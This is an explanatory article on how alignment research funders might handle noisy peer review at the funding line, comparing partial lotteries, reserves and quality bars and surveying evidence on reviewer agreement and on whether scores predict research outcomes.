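# Awarding alignment research grants when reviews are noisy: lotteries, reserves and the quality bar

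## The choice a funder faces at the funding line

AI alignment research is the study of how to build AI systems that do what people intend and stay under human control. Outside the large AI companies, much of this research depends on grants from philanthropists and governments. Funders usually receive more proposals than they can pay for, so they rank them using reviewers' judgments and fund from the top of the list until the money runs out. But reviewers disagree, and a different group might have produced a different ranking. Funders in other sciences have the same problem, and some now choose by lottery among the proposals their reviewers approve.

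In a round that closed in July 2026, the new grant programme grantmaking.ai had $1 million from one donor and received 581 applications. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated guide to funders in the field, the organisers screened out 143 applications, reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects received an average of about $30,000. At least 58 endorsed proposals therefore got nothing. If the organisers had ranked all 91, they could probably have trusted that the proposals at the top were better than those at the bottom. They would have had much less reason to trust the order of the proposals in places 30 to 36, but that order would have decided who got funded.

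The funding line is the point in a ranked list where the money for the round runs out. Suppose a funder has 100 proposals of equal size, money for 20, and three reviews of each. If reviewers give whole-number scores from 1 to 10, the smallest gap between two different averages is a third of a point, which one reviewer can create by giving a 7 instead of a 6. Only 28 different averages are possible, so some of the 100 proposals must tie, and the funding line may well fall between proposals with the same average.

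Noise is the part of a score that comes from chance or from who happened to review the proposal. It matters most near the funding line, where a small difference in score can decide whether a proposal is funded.

The quality bar is the lowest expected value at which a funder is willing to make a grant, whether or not money is left. Expected value is the average good a grant would do across its possible outcomes, weighted by how likely each is. The bar can be above or below the funding line. If 30 proposals in the example clear the bar, the money runs out after 20 grants and ten good proposals go unfunded. If only 12 clear it, the funder has money for eight more grants but no other proposals it is willing to fund.

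### How alignment funders award grants

Some funders publish an open call, set a deadline and compare all the applications, often in two stages. A single call might bring in 500 projects, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, the largest funder in the field. The budget may be fixed, as it was at grantmaking.ai, or flexible. Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, said in *A Call for AI Safety Research* that it expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months and could spend substantially more if the applications were good enough. Under terms like those, the number of projects funded depends more on the quality bar than on the budget.

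Other grants come from fund managers who decide at their own discretion. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research rather than applications. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, with about one full-time staff member, has made more than 150 grants since September 2023. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, takes five days on average to decide on its smallest grants. These managers seldom have scores to work from, and may not have a ranked list either. According to 80,000 Hours, they use a mix of personal heuristics, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the record of similar grants, and keep formal calculation mostly for sub-problems such as how many people will attend a conference. When a proposal arrives on its own, the manager judges it against their bar and against what they expect to see next month. A lottery is hard to fit into this process unless the manager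 first collects proposals into batches, but the manager has to consider how high to set the bar in every decision.

In regranting, a funder gives budgets to individuals and lets each spend independently. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which organises grants for the investor Jaan Tallinn and, since 2026, for Dustin Moskovitz, has around 40 such people, each with roughly $400,000 to $500,000 for fast grants between the main rounds.

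The same fund awards most of its money through the S-process, in which each member of a panel of evaluators states how valuable additional money would be for each applicant. Because evaluators fill in these values beyond the available budget, the organisers can work out what would have happened with more money. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025) reports the results for the 2025 round, which distributed about $35 million. Model Evaluation and Threat Research, a group that tests what AI models can do, would have received a further $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, and $1.21 million if it had been $15 million larger. Whistleblower Netzwerk, a German association, would have received nothing from the extra $5 million and $300,000 from the extra $15 million. These are marginal grants, which a funder would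 add if the budget rose slightly or drop if it fell. In practice, many marginal grants give more money to organisations that already have some, so a line between winners and losers does not fully describe the funder's choice.

The table lists the amounts Manifund attributes to each funder. All are estimates, many based on public statements of intent, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another.

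| Funder | What it is | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Foundation funded mainly by Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz | $409m | $1bn |
| OpenAI Foundation | Nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy | Adviser to major donors, with funds of its own | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic | Swiss nonprofit | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation | Pooled fund based in the UK and Sweden | no figure | $100m |
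| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Organiser of evaluator panels and regranting | $35m | $64m |
| Lightcone Commons | New evaluator panel for several funders | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps | about $15m | $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt | $10m | $20m |
| BlueDot Impact | Training organisation that makes small, fast grants | $0 | $11m |
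| GTR AI Safety Fund | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers | no figure | about $10m |
| Manifund | Platform for public proposals and regranting | $6m | $8m |
| Transformative AI Fund | Successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August 2026 | $1.2m | $4m |

The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, roughly three times the 2025 column. Coefficient accounts for more than half of it, but its $1 billion is for catastrophic risks, which include more than AI, so the total for AI safety may be lower. Funding has still clearly grown since 2017, when donors gave around $9 million by 80,000 Hours' estimate. Chen notes in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026) that staff of AI companies may soon add much more, now that Anthropic has gone public.

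### The Alignment Project's first round

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, leads an international fund called the Alignment Project and has published enough about the first round for readers to follow a proposal through it. The fund opened in July 2025 with a little over £15 million, for grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest, a short form with a word limit that included a rough budget. Under the rules in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), the institute's "Research Sponsors" judged each eligible form on five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the capacity of the team. The timetable allowed eight days between the 10 September deadline and the first results.

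UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted applicant then had about three weeks to work on the plan and budget with a Research Sponsor. Expert reviewers assessed the full proposals, and a selection board made the final decisions. The Sponsors did not sit on the assessment panel, since they might have argued for proposals they had helped to improve. Proposals had to pass all five criteria to succeed, and sixty did. The UK government announced them on 20 February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

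At most one applicant in eight got through the first stage, and about three in five of these finalists received a grant. AISI therefore made roughly 700 of its 740 or so rejections after its quickest reading of the shortest documents. Many of those applications may have been easy to reject, but the close cases among them got far less scrutiny than any of the 101 finalists. A funder who worries only about the order of the finalists would miss most of the decisions that noise could have changed.

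The funding line also moved during the round. OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners raised the total from £15 million to £27 million, or about £450,000 for each of the 60 projects. At that average, the original budget would have paid for about 33 projects. A proposal that the board ranked 40th would have missed out under the July 2025 budget but received funding under the February 2026 budget.

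AISI said in February that applications for a second round would open in the summer. But by August 2026, it had stated on the fund's page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. There are therefore no second-round results to compare with the first. The rules allowed the 41 finalists who missed out to revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, but none has opened.

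### Three responses to an uncertain order

A funder who does not trust the ranking near the funding line can follow it anyway, and most do. The alternatives are to draw lots, hold money back, or fund proposals further down the list.

A partial lottery is a draw among proposals that reviewers have already judged good enough to fund. In the example round, suppose that 30 of the 100 proposals clear the bar. The funder might fund the best ten outright and draw another ten from the remaining 20. The draw can change which proposals win, but the funder still makes 20 grants and spends the whole budget, as it would by following the ranking.

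A donor lottery uses chance to pick the person who will judge proposals, rather than the proposals themselves. Donors pool their money and the organisers draw one of them to decide where all of it goes, usually with chances in proportion to what each put in. A donor who contributes $5,000 to a pool of $100,000 has a 5 per cent chance of allocating the full $100,000, so the expected amount under that donor's control is still $5,000. This saves time because the winner can do the research on behalf of everyone. Fifty hours of research make little sense for a gift of $5,000 but may be worthwhile for one of $100,000. Donors in the effective altruism movement, which tries to direct charity to where it does the most good, have run such lotteries for years. The winner may then rank proposals in the ordinary way, with the usual noise. From here on, "lottery" means a draw among proposals.

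A reserve is money that a funder could spend now but deliberately keeps for later proposals. A funder with money for 20 grants might make 15 and keep the rest for the next round, hoping for better proposals or better information about the present ones. A good deal of the money that alignment funders leave unspent is not a reserve in this sense. Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, told prospective grantmakers that when the organisation hires one fewer of them, millions of dollars usually "just sit in an account for another year", as 80,000 Hours reports. That money goes unspent because nobody has time to investigate the grants, rather than because anyone has judged that it would do more good later.

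A funder that lowers its quality bar accepts proposals with a smaller expected value than it required before. If only 12 proposals in the example clear the bar, lowering it lets the funder make eight more grants with money it would otherwise have kept. If 30 clear it, lowering the bar has no effect by itself, because the money runs out before the funder gets that far down the list. To fund more proposals, it would have to bring money forward from later rounds or find another donor. Recent rounds suggest that this is often possible. The Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated $14 million to $28 million for its main round in 2026 and recommended $63 million, according to Manifund. Lightcone Commons planned a first round of $15 million to $25 million and now expects about $45 million.

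A funder therefore spends less now if it keeps a reserve and more if it lowers the bar. A partial lottery affects only who gets the money, so a funder can combine it with either option. In the example, the funder could fund ten proposals outright, draw five from the next 20 and hold back enough money to fund five more. Or it could borrow from next year's budget, fund the same ten outright and draw 15 from the next 20.

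Each choice also depends on different facts. Whether to draw lots depends on how well reviewers can distinguish between proposals close to the line. A funder with a perfect ranking would have no use for a draw unless it valued chance for another reason, such as fairness. But it would still have to decide whether its twentieth grant was worth more than what the same money could buy next year.

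## Estimating how far reviewers agree

A funder can estimate the noise in its ranking from scores it already has, if at least two people reviewed each proposal independently. The usual measure is inter-rater reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between proposals rather than differences between reviewers or chance. Researchers normally calculate it as an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores differ between proposals but never between reviewers of the same proposal, and 0 when two scores for the same proposal are no more alike than two scores for different proposals.

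### Calculating reliability by hand

Suppose that three reviewers score each of four proposals from 1 to 10.

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Variance of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 9, 6 | 8 | 3 |
| B | 6, 7, 8 | 7 | 1 |
| C | 5, 5, 8 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 1 |

Variance, a measure of spread, is the sum of the scores' squared distances from their average, divided by one less than the number of scores. The three scores for proposal A lie 1, 1 and 2 points from their average, so the squares add up to 6 and the variance is 6 divided by 2, or 3. The average variance across the four proposals is 2, which is the estimated noise in a single review.

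The four averages (8, 7, 6 and 5) have a variance of 1.67. Part of this is noise, because the averages would differ a little even if the proposals were equally good. Averaging three reviews cuts the noise variance to a third, from 2 to 0.67. Subtracting this from 1.67 leaves an estimated variance of 1 between the proposals.

The reliability of one review is therefore 1 ÷ (1 + 2), or 0.33, and the reliability of the average of three is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.67), or 0.60. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021) define both figures this way in *When zero may not be zero*. If one review has reliability r, the average of n reviews has reliability nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) (the Spearman–Brown formula). A study that reports 0.33 and another that reports 0.60 may therefore have found the same level of agreement between reviewers. A funder that ranks proposals by their average score needs the figure for the average.

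One common scale calls reliability below 0.4 poor, 0.6 to 0.74 good and 0.75 or more excellent. Working out how a given reliability would affect funding decisions is more useful, and the next table does this for the example round of 100 proposals, with money for 20. It assumes that the noise and the differences between proposals both follow a bell curve. A proposal's "true score" here means the average it would get from a very large number of similar reviewers, who could still all be wrong about the value of the research.

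| Reliability of the average score | Winners a second panel would also pick | Winners in the top 20 by true score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 0.2 | 6 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| 0.4 | 8 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| 0.6 | 10 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| 0.75 | 12 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

Even with reliability rated excellent on the scale, a second panel would replace eight of the 20 winners. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) addresses the same problem in general terms and derives a lower bound on the false positive rate from the reliability.

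### What the largest studies found

The largest of these studies, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. It was a registered report, so referees approved the research plan before the team analysed the data. Removing incomplete records and applications with fewer than two comparable reviews left 89,284 reviews. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The average score, typically taken over three to five reviews, had a reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. For exactly three reviews, as in the example round, the Spearman–Brown formula gives about 0.40 to 0.55.

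Erosheva and colleagues found somewhat higher figures in the United States. They analysed a random sample of 2,076 applications for the R01, the main research grant of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and all 72 applications to a biomedical programme reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. They also compiled results from earlier studies. The table combines their figures with the Norwegian ones and with two NIH experiments that the next part describes.

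| Funder or reviewing body | Applications | Quality range | One review | Average score (reviews per application) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Institute of Biological Sciences | 72 | No restriction | 0.37 | 0.64 (3) |
| NIH | 2,076 | No restriction | 0.34 | 0.61 (3) |
| US National Science Foundation | 150 | No restriction | 0.18–0.37 | 0.48–0.68 (about 4) |
| Norwegian Cancer Society | 1,050 | No restriction | 0.29 | 0.65 (4.7) |
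| Kavli Trust, Norway | 297 | No restriction | 0.26 | 0.61 (4.5) |
| Austrian Science Fund | 8,329 | No restriction | 0.26 | 0.50 (2.8) |
| Research Council of Norway | 21,627 | No restriction | 0.23 | 0.50 (3.5) |
| Foundation Dam, Norway | 1,716 | No restriction | 0.18 | 0.50 (4.6) |
| Australian Research Council | 2,331 | Top 78 per cent | 0.15–0.17 | 0.44–0.46 (about 4) |
| NIH | 48 | All funded eventually | about 0.08 | 0.20 (3) |
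| NIH | 25 | All funded, roughly the top 18 per cent | 0 | 0 (3) |

In studies that cover the whole range of applications, the average of three or four reviews usually has a reliability between 0.5 and 0.65. None of the funders in these studies specialises in AI, but 0.5 is a reasonable starting guess for an alignment funder that has never measured the reliability of its own reviews.

Reviewers' scores can be close together and still have low reliability. At the Foundation Dam, a Norwegian health charity, scores differed from the application's mean by an average of only 0.54 points on a scale from 1 to 7. This was the closest agreement of the four funders, but the foundation also had the lowest reliability for a single review. Its applications all received similar scores, so even small disagreements were enough to change their ranking. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation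 Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found very high agreement among reviewers for a European fellowship scheme, but this may be because they also measured how close the scores were. They suggested that the high quality of the proposals might partly explain the agreement. When reviewers give nearly every proposal a high score, they agree closely, but their scores give the funder little basis for choosing between proposals.

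### Studies of strong proposals only

The zero in the table's last row comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). Pier, Brauer and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to judge 25 applications in a replica of the NIH process, found no agreement among the reviewers, and concluded that the outcome depended more on the reviewer than on the research. The result has been influential, and other writers have cited it as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary.

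Erosheva and colleagues object that NIH had funded all 25 applications, at the first or second attempt. Reliability measures how large the differences between proposals are relative to the noise. If a study leaves out the weak proposals, the differences shrink but the noise does not, so reliability falls even though the reviewers are no worse. Suppose the small table above included only A and B, whose averages are 8 and 7. The variance of those averages is 0.5, less than the 0.67 that noise alone would produce, so the estimated difference between the proposals is zero, and so is the estimated reliability. With C and D included, the reliability of one review was 0.33.

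The real data behaved similarly. When Erosheva and colleagues kept only the best 70 per cent of applications or fewer, their estimate of reliability dropped to zero in both American datasets. They also point out that with only two or three reviews per proposal, the standard method can return zero by chance even when the true reliability is above zero.

Their demonstration probably overstates the effect, because they picked the "best" applications using the same scores whose reliability they then measured. This directly removes high and low averages, including those that were high or low by chance. Pier and colleagues, by contrast, had chosen their applications using NIH's earlier decisions. A reliability estimate of zero among strong proposals is therefore compatible with decent reliability overall, but the objection doesn't show that reviewers can tell strong proposals apart.

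A larger experiment suggests that reviewers do agree, though only slightly. For *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) recruited 412 scientists to review 48 NIH proposals under fictitious applicant names. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt. The other half were the original versions of proposals that it had rejected and then funded after revision. Each proposal received about 26 reviews, so the estimate of agreement does not rest on only two or three reviews per proposal. The average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.2, and the team estimated that 12 reviews would be needed to reach 0.5. The proposals were more varied than the 25 in Pier's study, but still did not include the weakest applications that NIH receives.

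Schmaling and Gallo (2024), in *An experimental study of simulated grant peer review*, gave 605 experienced reviewers short summaries of invented proposals and asked for six scores on each, one overall and five for separate criteria. The reliability of a single review was 0.61 for a summary with no weaknesses, and between 0.26 and 0.28 for summaries that described a risky method, a risky investigator or both. These figures measure whether reviewers gave the same pattern of scores across the six headings of one proposal, not whether they would put different proposals in the same order, so they cannot settle the argument about NIH. A simpler and more useful finding is that 55 per cent of reviewers gave the flawless proposal the same overall score, compared with 29 to 39 per cent for the flawed ones.

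The full-range figure is right for a funder ranking every application, but too optimistic for one ordering a shortlist. The UK AI Security Institute cut more than 800 expressions of interest to 101 before its expert reviewers saw any full proposals, so the experts' scores were probably less reliable among those 101 than they would have been across all the applicants. NIH tells reviewers to score each application against the whole range of possible applications, and Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers might draw finer distinctions if asked to compare only the finalists. That is plausible and easy to try, but they propose it as a subject for research and have not tested it.

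### What happens when a second panel decides

Because reliability describes scores and applicants care about decisions, some researchers have tried to measure directly how many funding decisions a different set of reviewers would reverse.

Cole, Cole and Simon (1981), in *Chance and consensus in peer review*, sent new reviewers 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics that the US National Science Foundation had already decided on. The foundation had funded half of them. The new reviewers' ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the decisions, whereas coin tosses would have reversed half. The reviewers therefore agreed more than they would have by chance, but for many applicants the decision depended on which reviewers they got.

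*Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011) used a cheaper method on 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council. In 2009, 45 panels of seven to 13 members had scored the proposals, according to Lab Online's *Winning research funding roulette can come down to chance*. The researchers simulated other possible panels by repeatedly drawing at random from the scores members had given, a technique known as bootstrapping. About 9 per cent of proposals won funding every time, 61 per cent never did, and 29 per cent sometimes did. Of the proposals the council had funded, 59 per cent would sometimes have missed out.

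Bootstrapping needs no new reviews, but it tends to make decisions look more stable than they are. It resamples the first panel's scores instead of drawing new reviewers, as a real second panel would. A proposal that drew unusually generous reviewers therefore keeps their scores in most of the simulated panels.

The evidence closest to AI alignment comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which has twice sent a sample of submitted papers to two separate committees. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent. Each accepted about 44 papers, but only 22 were accepted by both, so each committee rejected about half of what the other accepted. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin, Liang and colleagues, 2023) reports that in 2021 the committees disagreed on 23 per cent of 882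 papers, and that about half of the accepted papers would again have changed with a different committee. If two committees had each chosen a quarter of the papers at random, they would have shared only a quarter of their choices. The paper also concludes that a more selective conference would make more arbitrary decisions, which matters to funders because many accept a smaller share of applications than NeurIPS does of papers.

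Those committees were judging finished papers. Judging work that nobody has done yet, as grant reviewers must, is presumably harder. But one direct test of funding panels gave a more encouraging result. The Australian medical research council put 60 applications for early-career fellowships before two panels, without telling members which applications were duplicates. Both panels funded 23 per cent of the applicants and both rejected 60 per cent, so they agreed on 83 per cent. An applicant funded by one panel therefore had about a three in four chance of being funded by the other. Fellowship panels judge applicants' past work as well as their plans, and past work may be easier to agree on.

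The newest comparison, *Applicants as reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2026), is less encouraging. It studied a 2024 call by the Volkswagen Foundation, a private German funder, which judged the same 140 proposals in two ways. The 323 applicants and co-applicants reviewed each other's proposals, with about ten reviews for each. Separately, staff shortlisted half the proposals and a panel of eight experts chose among them. The applicants picked ten proposals and the panel picked 11, but only three were on both lists. Random choice would have produced an overlap of about one. Some of the disagreement may have come from the many differences between the two processes rather than noise. But bootstrapping the applicants' reviews alone kept an average of only 5.5 of their ten winners, and no proposal won every time.

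Panel discussion can hide the problem but doesn't remove it. Pier (2017) studied four mock NIH panels that scored applications from the same pool. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) reports the results as Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Before discussion, agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but between panels it was −0.05. Panel members had persuaded one another, but different panels had settled on different scores. A funder that sees only the agreed score can't detect this disagreement between panels.

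### Why screening can work when the ranking does not

Reviewers may still be able to recognise a weak proposal. Suppose the average of three reviews in the example round has a reliability of 0.6. The chance that a proposal finishes in the top 20 then depends on its true position as follows.

| True position among 100 | Chance of finishing in the top 20 |
|---|---|
| 5th | 75 per cent |
| 20th | 38 per cent |
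| 50th | 9 per cent |
| 75th | 1 to 2 per cent |

About 19 of the 20 winners would come from the true top half, so a funder could trust the reviewers to keep out most of the weak proposals. But even the fifth-best proposal would have about a one in four chance of missing out. Errors are more likely near the funding line because a proposal just below it needs only a little luck to cross, while one far below needs several generous reviewers.

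*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports how often pairs of reviewers put an application on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold. Pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones, even though their scores were further apart for the poorer applications. This can happen because two reviewers who rate a proposal "fair" and "deficient" both place it below the threshold, while ratings of "excellent" and "good" may fall on opposite sides of it.

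However, high agreement about rejections is partly due to chance. If two panels each reject 80 per cent of proposals at random, the second will, on average, reject 80 per cent of the proposals that the first rejected. The Volkswagen Foundation trial provides better evidence for screening. Butters and colleagues found that nine of the applicants' ten winners were on the staff's shortlist of 70, compared with five expected by chance. Eight of the ten were also among the 42 proposals that the panel discussed, compared with three expected by chance. The two groups shared only three final choices, but they largely agreed on which proposals deserved a closer look.

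### Where disagreement comes from

Adjusting each reviewer's scores to a common average corrects for some reviewers being stricter than others. When Hesselberg and colleagues tried this, disagreement fell by only 1.5 per cent, because most of it came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. In the Volkswagen Foundation trial, by contrast, differences between reviewers accounted for 20 per cent of the variation in scores and differences between proposals for just 9 per cent. The reviewers there were applicants who each scored only four or five proposals and may have had different ideas of what the scale meant. The adjustment is easy to calculate, so a funder may as well check whether it matters in its own round, at least where each reviewer has scored enough proposals to show a tendency.

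Reviewers are also inconsistent when they score the same proposal twice. Schmaling and Gallo asked 83 of their reviewers to score the same summaries again two weeks later. The reliability of the overall score was 0.61 for the flawless proposal and 0.00, 0.53 and 0.62 for the three flawed versions. The estimates for the flawed versions are rough because only 26 to 30 people rescored each one.

Some disagreement arises because reviewers know different things. A proposal might aim to prove theorems about when an AI system would accept being switched off. A mathematician might give it a 9 because the theorems are new and the plan to prove them is sound. An engineer might give it a 4 because no developer could apply the theorems to a real system. Both may be right, and a funder that picks reviewers for their different expertise should expect this. An intraclass correlation still counts the gap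 as noise. Hesselberg and colleagues predicted that specialists chosen for their knowledge of a subject would agree more than general panel members, but found that the specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more. The researchers suggest that experts may see more of the issues on which informed people differ.

For this reason, a funder should not pursue agreement for its own sake. Of the criteria that Forscher and colleagues tested, reviewers agreed most about the investigator, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count. A funder could therefore increase agreement by giving more weight to reputation, without choosing better research. When scores are far apart, it makes sense to read the comments to find out whether one reviewer has made a mistake or the two are judging different things. But even when a disagreement is well founded, the applicant's result still depends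 on which experts the funder happened to ask, and the ranking is less stable if the mix of specialists varies from proposal to proposal.

### Testing a funder's own panel

The most direct test is to send a random subset of proposals to a second panel and count how many funding decisions differ. In the example round, the funder might pick 30 of the 100 proposals at random before any scores come in, then recruit a second set of reviewers from the same pool, give them the same instructions and collect three reviews per proposal. The panels should not see each other's scores, know which proposals are duplicates or discuss them with each other. This adds 90 reviews to the original 300.

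The funder then takes the top six of the 30 proposals on each panel's list, matching the 20 per cent it funds overall, and counts how many appear in both top sixes. It should expect about one by chance and about three if reliability is 0.6. It should also record how many proposals both panels left out, because that measures the screening.

Six winners are too few for a precise answer. If three of the six were on both lists, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of winners that a second panel would also choose would run from 12 to 88 per cent. The scores carry more information than the decisions. The correlation between the two panels' averages estimates the reliability of an average score. If it were 0.6 with 30 proposals, the interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, which is still wide but would rule out a panel choosing at random. Repeating the test in later rounds and pooling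 the results would narrow the interval.

The funder should decide in advance what to do when the panels disagree. The Volkswagen Foundation promised to fund the choices of both processes, which was fair to applicants but required extra money. A cheaper rule is to let the first panel's decision stand and use the second only for measurement. Independent panels may be harder to arrange in alignment research, because the field is small and many potential reviewers know one another's views. Two panels from the same circle could agree more closely than reviewers from outside it would, so the test would overstate how far reviewers agree in general.

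No alignment funder is widely known to have run a duplicate-panel test, though some may have done so privately. Several could start by estimating agreement from the scores they already have. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, could compare the values its evaluators entered for the same applicants before any discussion. A manager who decides on grants one at a time could give a colleague a random sample of past applications, with the decisions removed, and see how many the colleague would have decided differently.

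The UK AI Security Institute could test its first stage, where most of its rejections occurred. A second member of staff could reread 50 of the roughly 700 rejected forms, chosen at random. If they would have shortlisted five, that would suggest they would shortlist about 70 of all the rejected forms, compared with the 101 applications that went through.

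## Checking whether scores predict results

Predictive validity is how well scores given before funding forecast the value of the work done afterwards. Agreement between reviewers, or between whole panels, does not guarantee it. For example, three reviewers might all give a 9 to a plan for detecting when an AI model is lying because they have read the same papers and think the method is promising. If the method then fails on larger models, their agreement will not have helped the funder predict the result.

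Disagreement among reviewers limits how well scores can predict results. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. The correlation between a score and any later result cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.6, the limit is 0.77. The actual correlation could be anywhere below that, and a funder can find it only by comparing scores with results.

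### Why rejected proposals leave little evidence

A funder can see what its grantees produced, but a rejected project usually never happens, or happens later in another form with someone else's money. *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures* (Gallo and Glisson, 2018) reviewed 48 studies that compared review decisions with measures of research quality or impact. Of the studies that included unfunded applicants, 91 per cent found at least some predictive validity, compared with 71 per cent of those that looked only at funded work.

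The higher figure is hard to interpret, since the money may have helped winners publish more than losers even if the reviewers chose badly. Some researchers avoid this problem by comparing applicants' records from before the decision. Winners usually had better records, although the best of the rejected applicants were about as good. But this shows only that reviewers can recognise good past work, and a funder could judge past work from a list of publications. Comparing funded projects with one another removes the effect of winning but leaves out most of the applications. A lottery is the best way to measure the effect of the money, because winners and losers then differ only by chance.

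Many funded projects fail. Gallo and Glisson looked again at 227 biomedical grants, each worth about $1 million over four years, and found that a third had led to no publications. The productive grants had scored only slightly better than the unproductive ones, with a median of 1.7 compared with 1.9 on a scale where 1 is best and 5 is worst. Few studies have tried to count good proposals that funders turned down. One attempt, based on applicants' later publication records, put the rate of wrong rejections at 32 to 48 per cent.

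*Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites a systematic review of 105 studies, which found that reviewers' judgments predict project outcomes weakly, if at all, and that the best-documented effect of grant review is a bias against innovative work. If alignment panels share that bias, it could be harmful, because the field is young and has few established methods to favour.

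### Two analyses of the same NIH grants

The largest body of evidence comes from NIH's R01 grants. NIH gives each application a percentile score, which ranks it against others that the same committee reviewed, with 0 as the best. Li and Agha (2015) linked the scores of 137,215 grants funded between 1980 and 2008 to the publications, citations and patents that followed. A score 10 points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer patents. Clancy points out in *What does peer review know?* that this holds even between applicants who look similar on paper and went before the same committee in the same year, which suggests that the reviewers noticed something that was not in the applicants' CVs.

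Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, analysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with a score of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Within this group, the score accounted for about 1 per cent of the variation in citations. If one grant were drawn from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, someone using the scores to pick the more-cited grant would be right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 per cent had no citations. Fang and colleagues suggested that reviewers might identify the top 20 per cent and let NIH choose among them at random or according to its priorities.

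The figures for the two groups of grants suggest that the range of scores explains less of the disagreement between the two papers than people often assume. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* supports that explanation by suggesting that reviewers may be able to identify the top 2 per cent and the weak proposals, but not to rank those between the 2nd and 20th percentiles, where NIH usually has to draw the line.

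| | All funded grants | Grants scoring 20 or better |
|---|---|---|
| Number of grants | 137,215 | 102,740 |
| Spread of scores (standard deviation) | 10.2 points | about 5.6 points |
| Citations lost per point of worse score | about 5 | 9.6 |
| Correlation between score and citations | about 0.09 | 0.09 |

The last two figures for all funded grants are rough calculations. Grants averaged 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. Before adjusting for the applicant's record, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with about 19 per cent (54) fewer citations. Dividing 54 by 574 gives a correlation of 0.09.

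Leaving out the weaker grants nearly halved the spread of scores, which would normally have weakened the correlation by a similar amount. But citations fell faster per point among the best-scored grants, which made up for this. The correlation was weak in both groups. The papers differ mainly in the question they answer. Li and Agha show the relationship is real, and Fang and colleagues show it is too weak to tell a funder much about any single grant.

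The evidence that scores carry no information between the 2nd and 20th percentiles is also weaker than it looks. The 54 per cent figure covers all of the top 20 percentiles, including the top 2. Fang and colleagues also found that only grants at the 2nd percentile or better had significantly more citations than every group below them, but this is a strict test. With about 5,000 grants at each percentile and enormous variation in their citations, a true difference of ten citations between neighbouring percentiles would usually go undetected.

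A weak correlation can still be useful when a few projects produce most of the results. Suppose NIH could fund only the best-scored fifth of the grants that Fang and colleagues studied. At 9.6 citations per point, these grants would average about 70 more citations than a random draw from the same group, or roughly a quarter of what a typical grant receives. The weakness of the correlation also explains why small studies often find nothing. Fang and colleagues cite an analysis of about 400 NIH grants that found no relationship between score and publications, but a study of that size would miss a correlation of 0.09 more often than not.

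Neither paper covers the applications that NIH rejected. About 1 per cent of the grants in Li and Agha's data had scores worse than 50, and NIH presumably funded them because its staff saw something the panel had missed. These grants did better than their scores predicted. They are too few and too unusual to show how rejected proposals in general would have done, but they are some evidence that staff can make good exceptions.

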